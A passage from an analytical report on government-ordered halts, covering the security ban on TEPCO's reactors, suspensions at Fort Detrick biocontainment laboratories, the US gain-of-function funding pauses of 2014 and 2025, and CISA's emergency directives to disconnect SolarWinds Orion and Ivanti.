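The 32 months of delay cannot all be attributed to the order, because other obstacles overlapped with it. A reactor can start only when its owner has met every condition, so the last condition met determines the start date. For example, if the regulator clears a plant in month 32, builders finish in month 40 and the governor consents in month 55, the plant starts in month 55. It would start then even without the regulator's order.

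Unit 6 looks much like this example, since it started more than two years after the NRA lifted the order. If the prefecture would have consented at the same time without the order, the order caused no delay.

The obstacles may not have been independent, however. Local politicians could hardly approve a restart while the national regulator was still deciding whether TEPCO could keep intruders out, so the order may have postponed their whole debate. If it pushed every later step back by its full length, it caused a 32-month delay. The dates alone show only that the delay was somewhere between zero and 32 months.

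The security failures would have caused some delay even without an order, and even under a milder regulator. In March 2021 the NRA had already suspended the inspections that TEPCO needed before it could load fuel into unit 7, and Fuketa acknowledged that this had the same practical result as the ban. The news that the plant had gone unprotected for months must also have damaged trust in Niigata.

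Unit 7 was not ready to operate in April 2021 because TEPCO had not finished the safety upgrades. Before the NRA decided on the ban, the company had already changed the date for loading fuel from that spring to "undecided". TEPCO therefore could not have operated the unit during at least the first part of the ban, even if the NRA had allowed it.

### What a month of delay costs

Neither TEPCO nor the NRA seems to have published an estimate of what the order cost, but a rough calculation gives the scale. Units 6 and 7 can each produce 1,356 megawatts. Running 80% of the time, one of them would generate about 9.5 billion kilowatt-hours a year. If each kilowatt-hour saved ¥10 of imported fuel, the reactor would save about ¥95 billion a year, or ¥8 billion a month. The ¥10 figure is an assumption and would change with the price of gas.

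On that assumption, the order cost nothing per reactor if it caused no delay, ¥95 billion if it caused a year's delay, and about ¥250 billion if it caused 32 months' delay. The last figure is the upper limit, because it multiplies the yearly value of a reactor by the full length of the order. Uncertainty about how much delay the order caused therefore matters more than uncertainty about the price of fuel. The per-reactor cost applies to at most two of the plant's seven reactors, because only units 6 and 7 had passed the NRA's safety review.

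The inspection cost TEPCO very little. A journalist calculated that the fee for the planned 2,000 hours was less than ¥10 million, and at that rate the 4,268 hours it actually took would have cost about ¥20 million. Fuketa agreed that this was too cheap. He said that in the United States, high inspection fees and insurance premiums that rise with a plant's category give operators a financial reason to avoid trouble. The pressure on TEPCO came almost entirely from the prospect of an idle reactor, and it was weak as long as the reactor could not have started for other reasons.

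## Halts at the Fort Detrick high-containment laboratories

Since 2009, two laboratories at Fort Detrick, an Army base in Frederick, Maryland, have had to stop work with infected monkeys or growing cultures. One halted in 2009 over bad records and in 2019 over poor containment, and the other halted in 2025 after a researcher allegedly damaged protective equipment. Infected animals and cultures change during a halt, whereas TEPCO could leave its fuel in storage pools for more than two years with little change.

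The 2009 and 2019 halts took place at the U.S. Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases, which develops vaccines, treatments and tests. The U.S. Army (2020) describes it as the only Defense Department laboratory equipped for biosafety level 4, the highest containment level, used for viruses such as Ebola.

Much of the institute's work involves select agents, the pathogens and toxins that the US government lists as potentially severe threats to people, animals or plants. Under a 2002 law, a laboratory must register before it possesses, uses or transfers one. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs the registration programme with the Department of Agriculture. Their inspectors grade each breach of the rules by severity, and the laboratory has 14 days to say it disputes a finding. If the CDC suspends a registration, the laboratory must stop all work with select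 agents but can continue working with other germs in the same building.

### The freezer search of 2009

In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people and sickened 17 others. In July 2008 Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at the Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick, killed himself after learning that he would face charges. The FBI then announced that he alone was responsible. His lawyer maintained that he was innocent, and the case never came to trial.

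That December the Army tightened security at all five of its biological and chemical research centres. Boyce (2008), in *Army implements compliance and accountability program*, announced a week-long programme at the institute and the end of select-agent work at a pathology laboratory on the Walter Reed medical campus. The Army's surgeon general had suspended that work in April to concentrate on safety, accountability and training. Eight months later the Defense Department ended the work there permanently and moved it elsewhere.

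In January 2009 a spot check at the institute found 20 samples of Venezuelan equine encephalitis virus in a box that should have held 16, according to CBS News' *9,200 Uncounted Vials Found At Army Lab*. The four extra vials showed that the database was wrong. The commander, Colonel John Skvorak, suspended research on select agents in a memo of 4 February, effective that Friday, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *USAMRIID Suspends Select Agent Research*. Skvorak's deputy, Colonel Mark Kortepeter, said the commander had ordered the review without instruction from above. The spot check that prompted it, however, was part of the Army's new security programme.

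Staff searched 335 freezers and refrigerators for anything not listed in the database. The vials were tiny and easy to overlook in a large freezer, especially under clumps of ice at minus 80 degrees. The search lasted 16 weeks, until 27 May, slightly longer than the three months mentioned in Scientific American's *Army anthrax lab suspends research to inventory its germs*.

*Inventory Uncovers 9,200 More Pathogens* (Hernandez, 2009) reported that the inventory found 9,220 unlisted vials, compared with about 66,000 items in the database that February. Some contained Ebola virus, anthrax bacteria or botulinum toxin, and others held serum from Korean War-era patients. Most were stocks that researchers had left behind when they retired or moved. In the memo, Skvorak also blamed accounting and transcription errors. The institute destroyed about half of the vials and added the useful ones to the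 database. The 2009 discrepancy was the reverse of the one at Los Alamos, where the inventory had listed disks that never existed.

Research may not have had to stop while staff counted. A former scientist at the institute told ScienceInsider that earlier inventories had routinely found unlisted items, which staff added to the database while work continued (reposted by the blog The White Rose Resistance, 2009). A halt makes a count more reliable because scientists are not removing or adding vials during it. But the institute could have sealed about 21 freezers a week and left the others in use. Someone could then have moved vials out of a freezer before it was counted, a risk that matters much more if the purpose is to catch a thief than if it is to correct the records.

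### What a count of vials can miss

Kortepeter said that nothing in the database was missing, but this could not rule out the theft of an unlisted vial. If somebody had taken such a vial in 2007, it would have been in neither the database nor the freezer when the search began, so comparing them would not have revealed the theft.

Even a perfect inventory can miss a theft of bacteria, because bacteria multiply. A culture that doubles every hour grows about a millionfold in 20 hours, so a thief needs only a trace of living material and can leave the vial in its box, where it will still be counted. Uranium does not multiply, so a thief must take as much as he needs, and a plant can look for the loss by weighing what is left. Toxins such as botulinum toxin cannot reproduce either, so careful records of quantity are more useful for them than for bacteria.

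In 2008 the institute found that three vials of Venezuelan equine encephalitis virus were missing, and Army investigators concluded that they "were likely used up" without anyone recording it. That is plausible, since laboratories routinely use up samples, but the investigators inferred it from poor records.

The count was still worth doing because it got rid of several thousand dangerous samples that nobody was using and made it possible to notice if a whole vial later disappeared. But it did little to address the kind of crime that had prompted the Army's new security programme. The FBI had accused a man who worked with anthrax as part of his job, and catching such a person depends more on monitoring laboratory work than on counting stored samples.

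### The flooded steam plant and the 2019 halt

The institute's next halt, in July 2019, followed containment failures rather than a theft or an intrusion. The trouble began in May 2018, when a storm flooded and ruined the steam plant that sterilised the institute's wastewater, The Independent reported. The institute switched to chemical treatment, which required many changes to its equipment and working practices.

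Some of the most dangerous work had stopped long before the CDC ordered a halt. Emails the CDC later released show that in early January 2019 the institute was running its biosafety level 3 laboratories under modified procedures and waiting for the new treatment system before reopening level 4, where it hoped to start with a single suite. Staff were therefore returning to hazardous work with an unfamiliar system when CDC inspectors arrived in March.

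The inspectors' most urgent finding was that an employee had repeatedly stepped partway into a room without respiratory protection while colleagues inside were working on a primate on a necropsy table. Other infected primates were in open cages. The CDC classed this as a respiratory exposure to a select agent. The table of findings combines those from the March report with others from that year, which ABC7, a Washington television station, summarised from CDC documents.

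| What inspectors found | CDC's grade |
|---|---|
| An employee without a respirator partly entered a room with infected primates | Serious |
| The institute's checks had not ensured that staff understood their training | Serious |
| Staff propped open a door while moving large amounts of biohazardous waste | Serious |
| Nobody was verifying that the chemical wastewater treatment still worked as designed | Moderate |
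| The inventory of a toxin was inaccurate | Moderate |
| There were cracks in a ceiling and above a safety cabinet | Low |

The Army attributed many of the problems to the loss of the steam plant. The new wastewater treatment system may well have contributed to the confusion, but the most serious findings were about respirators, training and a door. The institute had tested the system before using it, but then failed to check that the disinfectant kept its strength in storage or that the pump kept its flow rate.

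The Army also maintained that employees' health was never at risk. This is hard to reconcile with the exposure described in the March report, even if the employee did not fall ill. The Army's narrower statement, that nobody had detected an infectious agent outside the containment areas, is consistent with the CDC's findings.

Some old problems had also returned. Ten years after the freezer search, the number of vials in two storage boxes did not match the records, and inspectors found the vials in different boxes. The institute's emergency plans also contradicted each other about whom to call. During a medical emergency in February 2018, a laboratory worker called the biosafety contact, as the plan for that suite required, so the guards did not know about the emergency and could not open the gate promptly.

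Inspectors found all this during a visit that the institute had been expecting since January. The previous October, a CDC inspector had told its staff that senior colleagues sometimes wondered why any inspections were announced. The inspectors partly made up for the advance notice by watching video of people at work.

On 18 July 2019 the CDC suspended the institute's registration until it corrected the deficiencies, according to Army Times' *The CDC shut down an Army lab that's working on an Ebola vaccine* (2019). The CDC, a civilian agency, stopped work at the military laboratory using the same power it has over a university. On 19 July the institute sent more responses to the March findings, and in August its staff wrote to the CDC about requesting reconsideration of another inspection report, from June.

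### Which projects stopped, and how they restarted

The CDC had suspended the institute's registration to work with select agents, so the halt applied only to agents on that list and could cover just part of a project. Mongilio (2019), in *Effect of USAMRIID shutdown on research at Fort Detrick unclear*, described a five-year project to develop antibody treatments for four lethal viruses and identified one of them, the Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever virus, as a select agent. If the other three were not on the list, the institute could legally have continued working on them, though a project that shares staff and methods across four viruses would probably have slowed anyway.

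In November 2019, after another inspection, the CDC lifted part of the suspension. Army leaders and the CDC then reviewed each set of studies before it could begin, which let the CDC see whether the new procedures worked for a few studies before allowing the rest. The CDC restored full registration in a letter dated 27 March 2020, just over eight months after the halt began.

By then the coronavirus pandemic had made the institute's work much more urgent. Its coronavirus research had never stopped, because the new virus was not a select agent. Four Maryland lawmakers welcomed the full restart, and Senator Chris Van Hollen said they had fought to get the institute the resources it needed for CDC approval, according to Roll Call's *Partial safety ban lifted at Army bio lab, lawmakers say* (2020). The CDC visited the site before approving the restart, and nothing suggests that it lowered its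 standards under pressure. But the Army's announcement does not include the inspectors' findings from that visit, so outsiders cannot check this.

No public estimate of the halt's cost is known. Roll Call reported that the Pentagon had withheld about 71% of the $104 million due to the institute and another Army laboratory that year. The reason was concern about financial management, so the withheld money does not count as a cost of the halt.

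Army inspectors had visited the institute with CDC inspectors in March 2019, but the Army's inspectors may not have been well prepared to judge it. In a follow-up to a 2016 report, the DoD Office of Inspector General found that the Army had not developed training for inspectors of select-agent laboratories. These inspectors relied on a general course for inspectors, technical courses from outside the department and their own experience.

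### The 2025 halt at the Integrated Research Facility

Fort Detrick also houses the Integrated Research Facility, which belongs to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency. The facility is one of the few places in the world where scientists can take medical scans of infected animals at biosafety level 4. The NIH stopped all research there at 5 p.m. on 29 April 2025.

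The NIH put the facility's director on leave and called the halt a safety stand-down, blaming "personnel issues involving contract staff that compromised the facility's safety culture", as quoted in Gizmodo's *RFK Jr.-Led HHS Has Shut Down Federal Lab*. More specific allegations came out later. *Elfreth Joins Maryland Delegation in Demanding Answers on Research Pause* (2025), from the office of Congresswoman Sarah Elfreth, refers to reports that someone had deliberately damaged protective equipment in a personal dispute between researchers. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. told senators that the FBI was investigating and that a contractor might have been exposed to Ebola. An unnamed source told Fox News that there had been repeated safety incidents since the previous administration.

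The incident took place on 10 March, seven weeks before the halt. The NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, said he did not hear about it until weeks afterwards, according to *Vindictive researcher at high-security NIH lab risked deadly outbreak over petty dispute*, an article in the conservative outlet The Blaze. If the immediate danger was one person tampering with equipment, removing that person and checking every suit would have dealt with it much sooner. Halting the whole facility in late April makes more sense as a response to a wider breakdown in safety, which is roughly how the NIH described it. The government has not published the evidence others would need to judge this.

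The NIH limited access during the stand-down. In June, Maryland's lawmakers asked how the agency was protecting the essential staff who remained to maintain the laboratory and its animals. The public record does not show how many animals there were, whether they survived, or what happened to samples from unfinished studies.

The facility's present status is also unclear. In a letter published on 18 March 2026, three members of Congress wrote as though the stand-down had ended, but asked when it ended, how much research had resumed and what had happened to the 168 people who worked there before the halt (Office of Senator Chris Van Hollen, 2026). They also asked for the FBI's findings and the status of the animals. No public reply has surfaced.

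Meanwhile, the NIH moved the facility into a different research division. The virologist Heinz Feldmann transferred there in August 2025 to run it, according to an email described in *Whistleblower Documents Highlight Serious Safety Concerns for NIH Virus Lab in Montana*, an article in the newsletter The Disinformation Chronicle. That would suggest the NIH intended to keep the facility open, but the lawmakers had also seen reports that its parent institute was giving less priority to biodefence. The facility may therefore have reopened without returning to its old work. This halt closed a particular building, unlike the 2014 and 2025 halts to research funding, which restricted types of experiment.

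### Stopping an experiment that is alive

Frozen samples can wait for a review to finish, as long as someone keeps the freezers running. During a halt, growing cultures still use up their nutrients, and infected animals still recover, get sicker or die. Many studies also require work on particular days.

Suppose a laboratory vaccinates a group of monkeys, plans to expose them to a virus on day 42 and observe them until day 70, and is ordered to stop work on day 30. If the halt lasts 16 weeks, as the one in 2009 did, work resumes on day 142. By then the animals' immunity may have faded so much that exposing them would no longer answer the original question. If so, the laboratory has to start again with new animals, which delays the study by 142 days: 112 for the halt and 30 for the work it has to repeat. Letting the original study finish before the halt would have taken 40 more days.

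When the institute halted work in 2009, it allowed animal studies already under way to continue. This exception was sensible because the problem was in the database, and finishing a study did not make the records any worse. The same exception would have been much harder to defend in 2019, when inspectors had found people behaving dangerously around infected primates, because each extra day of those experiments could have led to another exposure.

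Stopping the research does not remove all of that danger, because staff still have to feed infected animals and clean their cages in the same rooms, with the same protective equipment. In 2025, the remaining staff depended on the kind of equipment that a colleague had allegedly damaged. Killing the animals ends the risk to their keepers but also ends the study, so the animals die without producing the results that were meant to justify using them.

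Officials have to make these choices within days, usually before the review has established what went wrong. It would help if laboratories kept a current list of which studies they could freeze, which they should finish and which they would have to end early. They could also use the list afterwards to count their losses. No public account of the three halts gives the number of animals or experiments lost.

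## The pauses in gain-of-function research funding, 2014 and 2025

On 17 October 2014 the US government stopped giving any laboratory new funding for certain experiments on influenza viruses and the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, both severe respiratory diseases. The pause lasted 38 months. In May 2025 an executive order suspended federal support for a much broader class of research, and the work flagged under that order was still paused in late July 2026.

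In genetics, "gain of function" means any change that gives an organism a new or stronger ability. Such changes often occur naturally (Congressional Research Service, 2022). Policymakers use the term more narrowly, for work that scientists can reasonably expect to make a pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease. Researchers do this work to learn which natural changes to watch for and to prepare vaccines and drugs. The danger is that an altered pathogen escapes, or that somebody uses the published results to make one.

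### Bird flu in ferrets and the accidents of 2014

In 2012 two groups, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, published studies in which they made H5N1 bird flu spread between ferrets through the air. Influenza researchers suspended such work for about a year after an outcry, as Akst recounts in *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*. The US health department then wrote special rules for funding this research.

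The argument revived in the summer of 2014. Workers at a federal laboratory handled anthrax that may still have been alive, a federal influenza sample turned out to contain a dangerous bird flu, and forgotten vials of smallpox were found in a government storeroom. In *U.S. lifts funding ban on studies that enhance dangerous germs*, Steenhuysen (2017) traces the funding pause to the anthrax and bird flu breaches.

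None of these accidents involved gain-of-function experiments, according to the working group draft of *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research* (2016) by the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), the government's official adviser on such research. The government's reason for the pause was that the accidents had changed its estimate of the risks. That makes sense, because an accident shows how often skilled people make mistakes, while the harm from a mistake depends on what they are handling. Anthrax hardly ever passes from person to person, so an error endangers mainly the people exposed. The same error with an enhanced influenza virus could start a pandemic. But the pause did nothing to fix the problems at the laboratories where the accidents had happened, because it did not cover the work that had gone wrong.

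### A halt that worked through money

The U.S. Government (2014) said it would not fund projects that "may be reasonably anticipated" to make the three viruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible among them through the respiratory route. Testing natural viruses could continue unless the tests were likely to have the same effect.

The pause affected laboratories differently depending on their funding. In a list of questions and answers a month later, the U.S. Government (2014) explained that work under contract had stopped, while scientists with existing grants and laboratories with no federal money were asked to pause voluntarily. The request became harder for grant holders to refuse over time. NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) describes the pause as covering "new or continuation funding", so a scientist who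 carried on would have run out of money when the next instalment was due.

The pause did not cover computer modelling, research on isolated genes that produced no infectious virus, or most influenza surveillance (collecting and testing the strains that circulate in people and animals).

NIH first wrote to the leaders of 18 projects that might be affected and discussed the details of their experiments with them. When the pause ended, NIH director Francis Collins said that the number had eventually risen to 21 and that ten of those projects had received exceptions (Scientific American, *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*).

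Seven of the ten exceptions came within about two months. KRCU (2014) reported that they covered two influenza studies and all five studies that used mice to investigate MERS. An ordinary strain of the MERS virus does not make mice ill enough to be useful for testing vaccines and drugs, so the scientists were adapting the virus to mice. At a public meeting in December 2014, they argued that their changes would make the virus worse for mice but probably not for people. Thomas Inglesby, a prominent critic of the bird flu experiments, agreed with them. The researchers learned the next day that they could continue (GBH, *NIH allows restart of MERS research that had been questioned*, 2014).

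The rules allowed an exception only if the head of the funding agency found in writing that the research was urgently necessary for public health or national security. The argument about mice instead showed that the definition was too broad, because the government had written "mammals" when its main worry was people. The government used exceptions to correct this without rewriting the definition.

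Fouchier, who had received stop-work orders in October, did not apply for an exception. He asked the government to define the worrying experiments more precisely so that he could continue with the rest.

NIH also had to decide which experiments the definition covered. *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, an account by the advocacy group U.S. Right to Know, describes how an NIH committee considered one such case about two years into the pause. If the account is fair, it illustrates a weakness of halting research through its funder, since the agency that had funded a project also decided whether the pause applied to it.

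### Why a one-year pause lasted three

The government planned to finish in less than a year. It allowed six months for expert advice and three for writing a new policy.

| Step | Date | Months after the pause began |
|---|---|---|
| NSABB approves a framework for the risk-benefit study | May 2015 | 7 |
| The contractor's draft study appears | December 2015 | 14 |
| NSABB finalises its advice | June 2016 | 20 |
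| The White House issues guidance to departments | January 2017 | 27 |
| The health department adopts its framework and NIH lifts the pause | December 2017 | 38 |

The advice took 20 months instead of the planned six, and the policy took another 18 instead of three. Six months was unrealistic for the advice. That time had already passed when the NSABB approved a framework for the study (NSABB, 2015), and the study itself took eight months. The National Academies, which advise the government on science, also held two symposia.

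The delay after June 2016 is harder to excuse, because the government already had the study and the recommendations. The change of president in January 2017 probably explains part of it. But the pause had no expiry date, and the officials writing the policy lost nothing by taking longer. Exceptions had also released nearly half of the affected projects, including those with the strongest public case, which must have reduced the pressure to finish.

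The researchers also had no control over the condition for restarting their work. TEPCO could work towards lifting the ban on its nuclear plant by replacing detectors and changing how guards behaved, but a virologist with an excellent safety record could only apply for an exception or wait for the federal government to adopt a policy.

### What the risk-benefit study could measure

NIH hired Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy, to assess the risks and benefits of gain-of-function research. *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (Casagrande, 2016) summarises the firm's approach. The study covered laboratory accidents, deliberate misuse and possible benefits. It assessed how much more dangerous an altered virus would be than the natural strain in the same situation.

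Comparing risks avoided the question of how often laboratory accidents lead to infections outside, which nobody could answer well. But a relative risk means little without a baseline. If one kind of work has a one-in-a-million chance of causing an outbreak each year, and an alteration makes that ten times larger, the added risk is nine in a million. If another kind of work starts at one in a thousand and an alteration raises the risk by only half, the added risk is 500 in a million. A study that reported only the ratios would make the first alteration look worse, even though it adds less risk.

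The choice of natural strain also affected the comparison. For pandemic influenza, Gryphon initially used the 1918 virus, reasoning that the government already permitted research with it. NSABB's working group pointed out that almost any alteration looks modest next to such a dangerous strain, while a mild strain would have made alterations look large.

The working group nonetheless thought the study thorough and generally well done, and accepted its account of why a laboratory pandemic is unlikely in any given year. Only a small fraction of accidents breach containment, only a fraction of those infect anybody, and only a fraction of those infections spread. The data on accidents were too poor for these fractions to yield a reliable estimate of the overall risk. Fouchier had predicted in 2014 that whatever numbers emerged, the decision would "still be a judgment call by someone, somewhere",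 and this proved true of the size of the risk. The study was more useful for identifying which experiments could be replaced by safer ones and which seemed to offer something unique.

The working group concluded that the only gain-of-function research needing extra oversight was a small subset that could produce a pathogen both highly transmissible and highly virulent in humans. It added that some studies should not go ahead because their benefits could not justify the risk. It also recommended collecting data on laboratory accidents and overseeing the riskiest work in the United States regardless of who paid for it.

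### Did the 2017 framework answer the original concern?

The health department's framework required a panel of department officials and experts to review any proposal to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen that might cause a pandemic. *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*, from the University of Minnesota's CIDRAP news service, describes the framework's eight criteria. Among other things, the scientists had to show that the potential benefits justified the risks, that no safer method would work equally well, and that their laboratory could do the work safely and respond quickly to an accident.

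The government had stopped the research for three years to rethink it, but Collins did not regard the resulting framework as much of a change. He said it was "just a way of regularizing the process" that NIH had used for exceptions during the pause.

Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist who had long argued for tighter limits, called the framework a small step forward. His main objection was to the rule about safer methods. An applicant who asks whether one particular strain can evolve to spread between mammals will always pass, because only the dangerous experiment can answer that question. Lipsitch thought the answer was seldom worth having, since every natural strain is different. He was right that the rule would not block such an experiment, although reviewers could still reject it under the criterion on benefits. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers, considered that criterion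 too weak because it did not explicitly require benefits to exceed risks.

Inglesby complained that the framework did not explain how reviewers would judge a laboratory's competence. This was close to the original concern, since the 2014 accidents were failures of laboratory practice. Lipsitch similarly said he worried more about human mistakes than about engineering. The framework improved the choice of experiments, but as a funding rule it could do little about how carefully people worked in laboratories that had never applied to do gain-of-function research.

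Inglesby would also have liked to see the framework working before the government lifted the pause. With only 11 projects still stopped, officials could have reviewed a few, published what they learned and then considered the rest. That would have resembled the staged restart at Fort Detrick after the 2019 halt.

### The order of May 2025

Executive Order 14292 suspended federally funded research that might be "dangerous gain-of-function" work. NIH announced its first steps on 7 May 2025 in its *Implementation Update* (2025). According to the University of Maine's *New NIH “Dangerous Gain-of-Function” Research Requirements for Notification, Suspension, or Termination* (2025), NIH told institutions in June that it would terminate or suspend such research, which it defined to include any project that might enhance the ability of an infectious agent or toxin to cause disease or spread.

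| | 2014 pause | 2025 suspension |
|---|---|---|
| Agents covered | Influenza, SARS and MERS viruses | Any infectious agent or toxin |
| Existing grants | Voluntary pause | Suspension or termination |
| Time until a replacement policy | 38 months | About 14 months |
| Effect of the new policy on the halt | Lifted at once | Continues until agencies issue guidance and a review body exists |

The replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (U.S. Government, 2026), permanently bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, so the temporary halt has become a prohibition for some of the paused projects. The policy is dated 20 July 2026, and *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) gives its release date as 28 July.

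The ban applies to research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes and could also have "significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes include making an agent more harmful or transmissible, making it resistant to treatment, changing which hosts it can infect and recreating an extinct agent. Research with only the potential for such an outcome may receive funding after an independent board confirms that it does not meet the definition of dangerous research. The government will also stop funding all life sciences research in countries of concern.

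What the new policy prohibits depends on how reviewers distinguish a substantial risk from a potential one. It defines a potential outcome as one that experts would expect with a "non-trivial likelihood", but gives no threshold for "substantial". A footnote also instructs reviewers to weigh the benefits of work that contributes to vaccines and drugs, which is hard to reconcile with a flat prohibition. For example, adapting a virus to a new animal, as in the MERS experiments on mice, arguably changes the hosts it can infect. Whether such work could proceed would then depend on whether reviewers thought the consequences for society could be serious. In 2014 an agency head could have exempted the MERS experiments as urgent. The new policy offers faster review in emergencies but no exemption for research that meets the definition of dangerous.

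The July policy did not by itself restart any research. NIH said in a notice of 28 July, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), that all flagged research would remain paused until the agency had set its own requirements. The notice does not give the number of paused projects, so it cannot be used to compare the size of this pause with the 21 projects paused in 2014.

The policy gave the government 90 days, until 18 October 2026, to set up the review board. It gave two different deadlines for agencies to issue guidance, 120 days (17 November 2026) in one place and 180 days (16 January 2027) in another. The board then has about 90 days for an ordinary review. If agencies met the earlier deadline, a paused project that needed a full review would restart around mid-February 2027, about 21 months after the order. If they met only the later one, it would restart in April.

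It is unclear whether the agencies met the November deadline. The law firm Jones Day (2026) described the policy in a newsletter dated 17 November but did not mention any guidance from the agencies. Under the policy, a missed deadline would not automatically end the suspension, just as the first pause did not automatically end on its planned date in 2015.

### What did science lose?

The best-documented loss from the 2014 pause is the interruption to the MERS work, which lasted only two months. MERS had sickened hundreds of people in the Middle East and killed many of them, and scientists had no good small animal for testing treatments. If the 11 projects without an exception had all stopped completely for 38 months, they would have lost about 35 years of work combined. The true figure is probably lower, because the pause covered certain experiments and a project could continue with others.

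During the pause, Kawaoka's laboratory continued to study how bird flu adapts to mammals, but without using live virus. In 2017 he planned to propose the live-virus experiments that the pause had ruled out. Paul Duprex, a microbiologist at Boston University, said that colleagues' work had been in limbo and that they had spent time justifying it. He acknowledged that nobody knew whether the stalled experiments would have advanced the field.

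No known study has followed up on the 11 projects that received no exception, so it is unclear how many resumed after the pause or whether their results would still have been useful.

The case that the pause harmed surveillance is weaker, since the pause did not cover routine surveillance. Scientists lost experiments that might have helped them interpret surveillance results by showing which mutations in a wild virus should cause alarm. Samuel Stanley, who chaired NSABB in 2017, defended the experiments on this ground, arguing that dangerous strains would emerge naturally anyway. Lipsitch replied that the work had done almost nothing to improve preparedness. Inglesby took a middle position, noting serious disagreement about whether particular projects were useful to surveillance programmes in practice. Lipsitch's verdict seems too sweeping, because the Gryphon study found some benefits that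 appeared unavailable by other means, though it did not quantify them.

The objections to the 2026 policy are mostly predictions. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM 2026) warned that halting such broad categories of research would impede the country's response to outbreaks. Its strategy chief, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports similar warnings from infectious disease and biosafety specialists. Their worry about breadth is reasonable, because the 2014 definition named only three viruses and still covered five studies that even a leading critic thought should continue, while the new one applies to every biological agent.

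Supporters of strict limits see that breadth as an advantage. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, praises the policy for covering uncertain cases, because no list can anticipate everything researchers might try. This is a sound criticism of the 2014 approach, under which an experiment that made some other virus more transmissible would have remained eligible for federal money even if it was as dangerous as one with influenza. Whether the broader rule catches mainly dangerous work will depend on the review board's decisions, which it must report publicly each year.

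### Private money and foreign laboratories

A funding pause could move dangerous research to labs the government does not fund. Lipsitch argued in 2017 that the moratorium should extend to privately funded research, and NSABB's working group had already asked for oversight regardless of funding source. The 2026 policy still does not achieve this. It states that stopping all such work in the United States requires further legislation, and it leaves private funding to a working group.

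The policy reaches somewhat beyond federally funded work. An institution that receives any federal money for life sciences must identify gain-of-function work paid for by others and report it every year. The policy "strongly encourages" institutions without federal money to adopt similar oversight. Under the policy, failing to do so may count against them if they later apply for funding, which is a serious threat to a university but has no force against a company that never intends to seek a grant.

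No good evidence has surfaced that the 2014 pause drove research abroad or into private hands. Fouchier's case is weak evidence against this. His laboratory was in the Netherlands, outside American regulators' jurisdiction, but it depended on American money and received stop-work orders as American laboratories did. When the pause ended, he hoped to resubmit bird flu proposals that NIH had approved and then put on hold, which suggests that he had not found another sponsor for those studies. But a single case is limited evidence, and the 2014 pause did not require privately funded laboratories to report their work. The annual reports required by the 2026 policy could provide the first systematic count of privately funded research, though only at institutions that also take federal money.

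## Orders to disconnect hacked computer systems

An intruder in a hacked computer can keep stealing data or move on to other machines, so an order to disconnect it may give only hours to comply. The US government has standing authority to order its civilian agencies to disconnect systems. It ordered them to disconnect the network-monitoring software SolarWinds Orion in December 2020 and two Ivanti remote-access products in early 2024.

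### Whom an emergency directive binds

Both orders were emergency directives from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security. *ED 21-01*, the SolarWinds order, cites a law that lets the Secretary of Homeland Security direct an agency's head to take "any lawful action" with the agency's computer systems when a known or suspected threat seriously endangers its information security. The law delegates this power to CISA's director, and agencies must comply with the directives.

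The power does not cover the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies or "national security systems", a legal category that includes classified networks. CISA therefore could not order a shutdown like the 1999 shutdown of the weapons laboratories' classified computers.

CISA also cannot use these directives against private companies, except for systems they run on an agency's behalf. In *Supplemental Direction v2* (2024), FedRAMP, the federal programme that vets cloud services, reminded cloud providers holding federal information that the Ivanti directive covered them. But most users of a hacked product are usually outside the government. GAO's *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022) reports that SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers could have received its compromised software and that the intruders then broke into fewer than 100 of them.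 A White House official counted nine federal agencies among the victims. CISA could order agencies to disconnect the software but could only advise other users to do so.

CISA can order federal agencies to disconnect their systems, but officials need a different power to act on computers outside the federal government. In March 2021, after hackers exploited flaws in Microsoft's email servers, CISA ordered agencies to update or disconnect theirs. The following month, the Justice Department obtained a court warrant to remove the hackers' remote-control programs from victims' servers in the United States.

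### The SolarWinds order of December 2020

Agencies used Orion to monitor and manage their networks, which gave the software access to many other machines. Russia's foreign intelligence service had hidden a backdoor for secret remote access in Orion updates that customers could download from late March to early June 2020. A security company found the first evidence in November.

CISA (2020) issued its order on the night of Sunday 13 December. Agencies had to disconnect or power down the listed versions of Orion immediately, because CISA knew of no other way to contain the danger. By noon the next day, each department's chief information officer had to attest that the department had complied.

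The order at first covered a wide range of versions. Five days later, CISA identified the smaller group that contained the backdoor. Starting wide was sensible because CISA could easily exempt harmless versions later, while omitting a compromised version would have given the intruders more time. But the halt also deprived agencies of a tool for watching their networks while they were looking for intruders.

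CISA also told agencies not to reinstall Orion with SolarWinds' forthcoming patches until CISA gave further guidance. SolarWinds had unknowingly distributed the backdoor in its updates, so its word that a new update was clean was not enough. The National Security Agency examined the new version and verified that it no longer contained the known malicious code.

On 6 January 2021, CISA set conditions for using Orion again that depended on what each agency had found.

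| State of the network | Condition for using Orion |
|---|---|
| Never ran a version with the backdoor | Upgrade and tighten security settings |
| Ran one, but forensic analysis showed that the malware had at most contacted its operators | Report the findings to CISA, rebuild Orion completely and reset every account it used |
| Ran one, and the intruders had gone further | Stay disconnected, and do not rebuild without consulting CISA |

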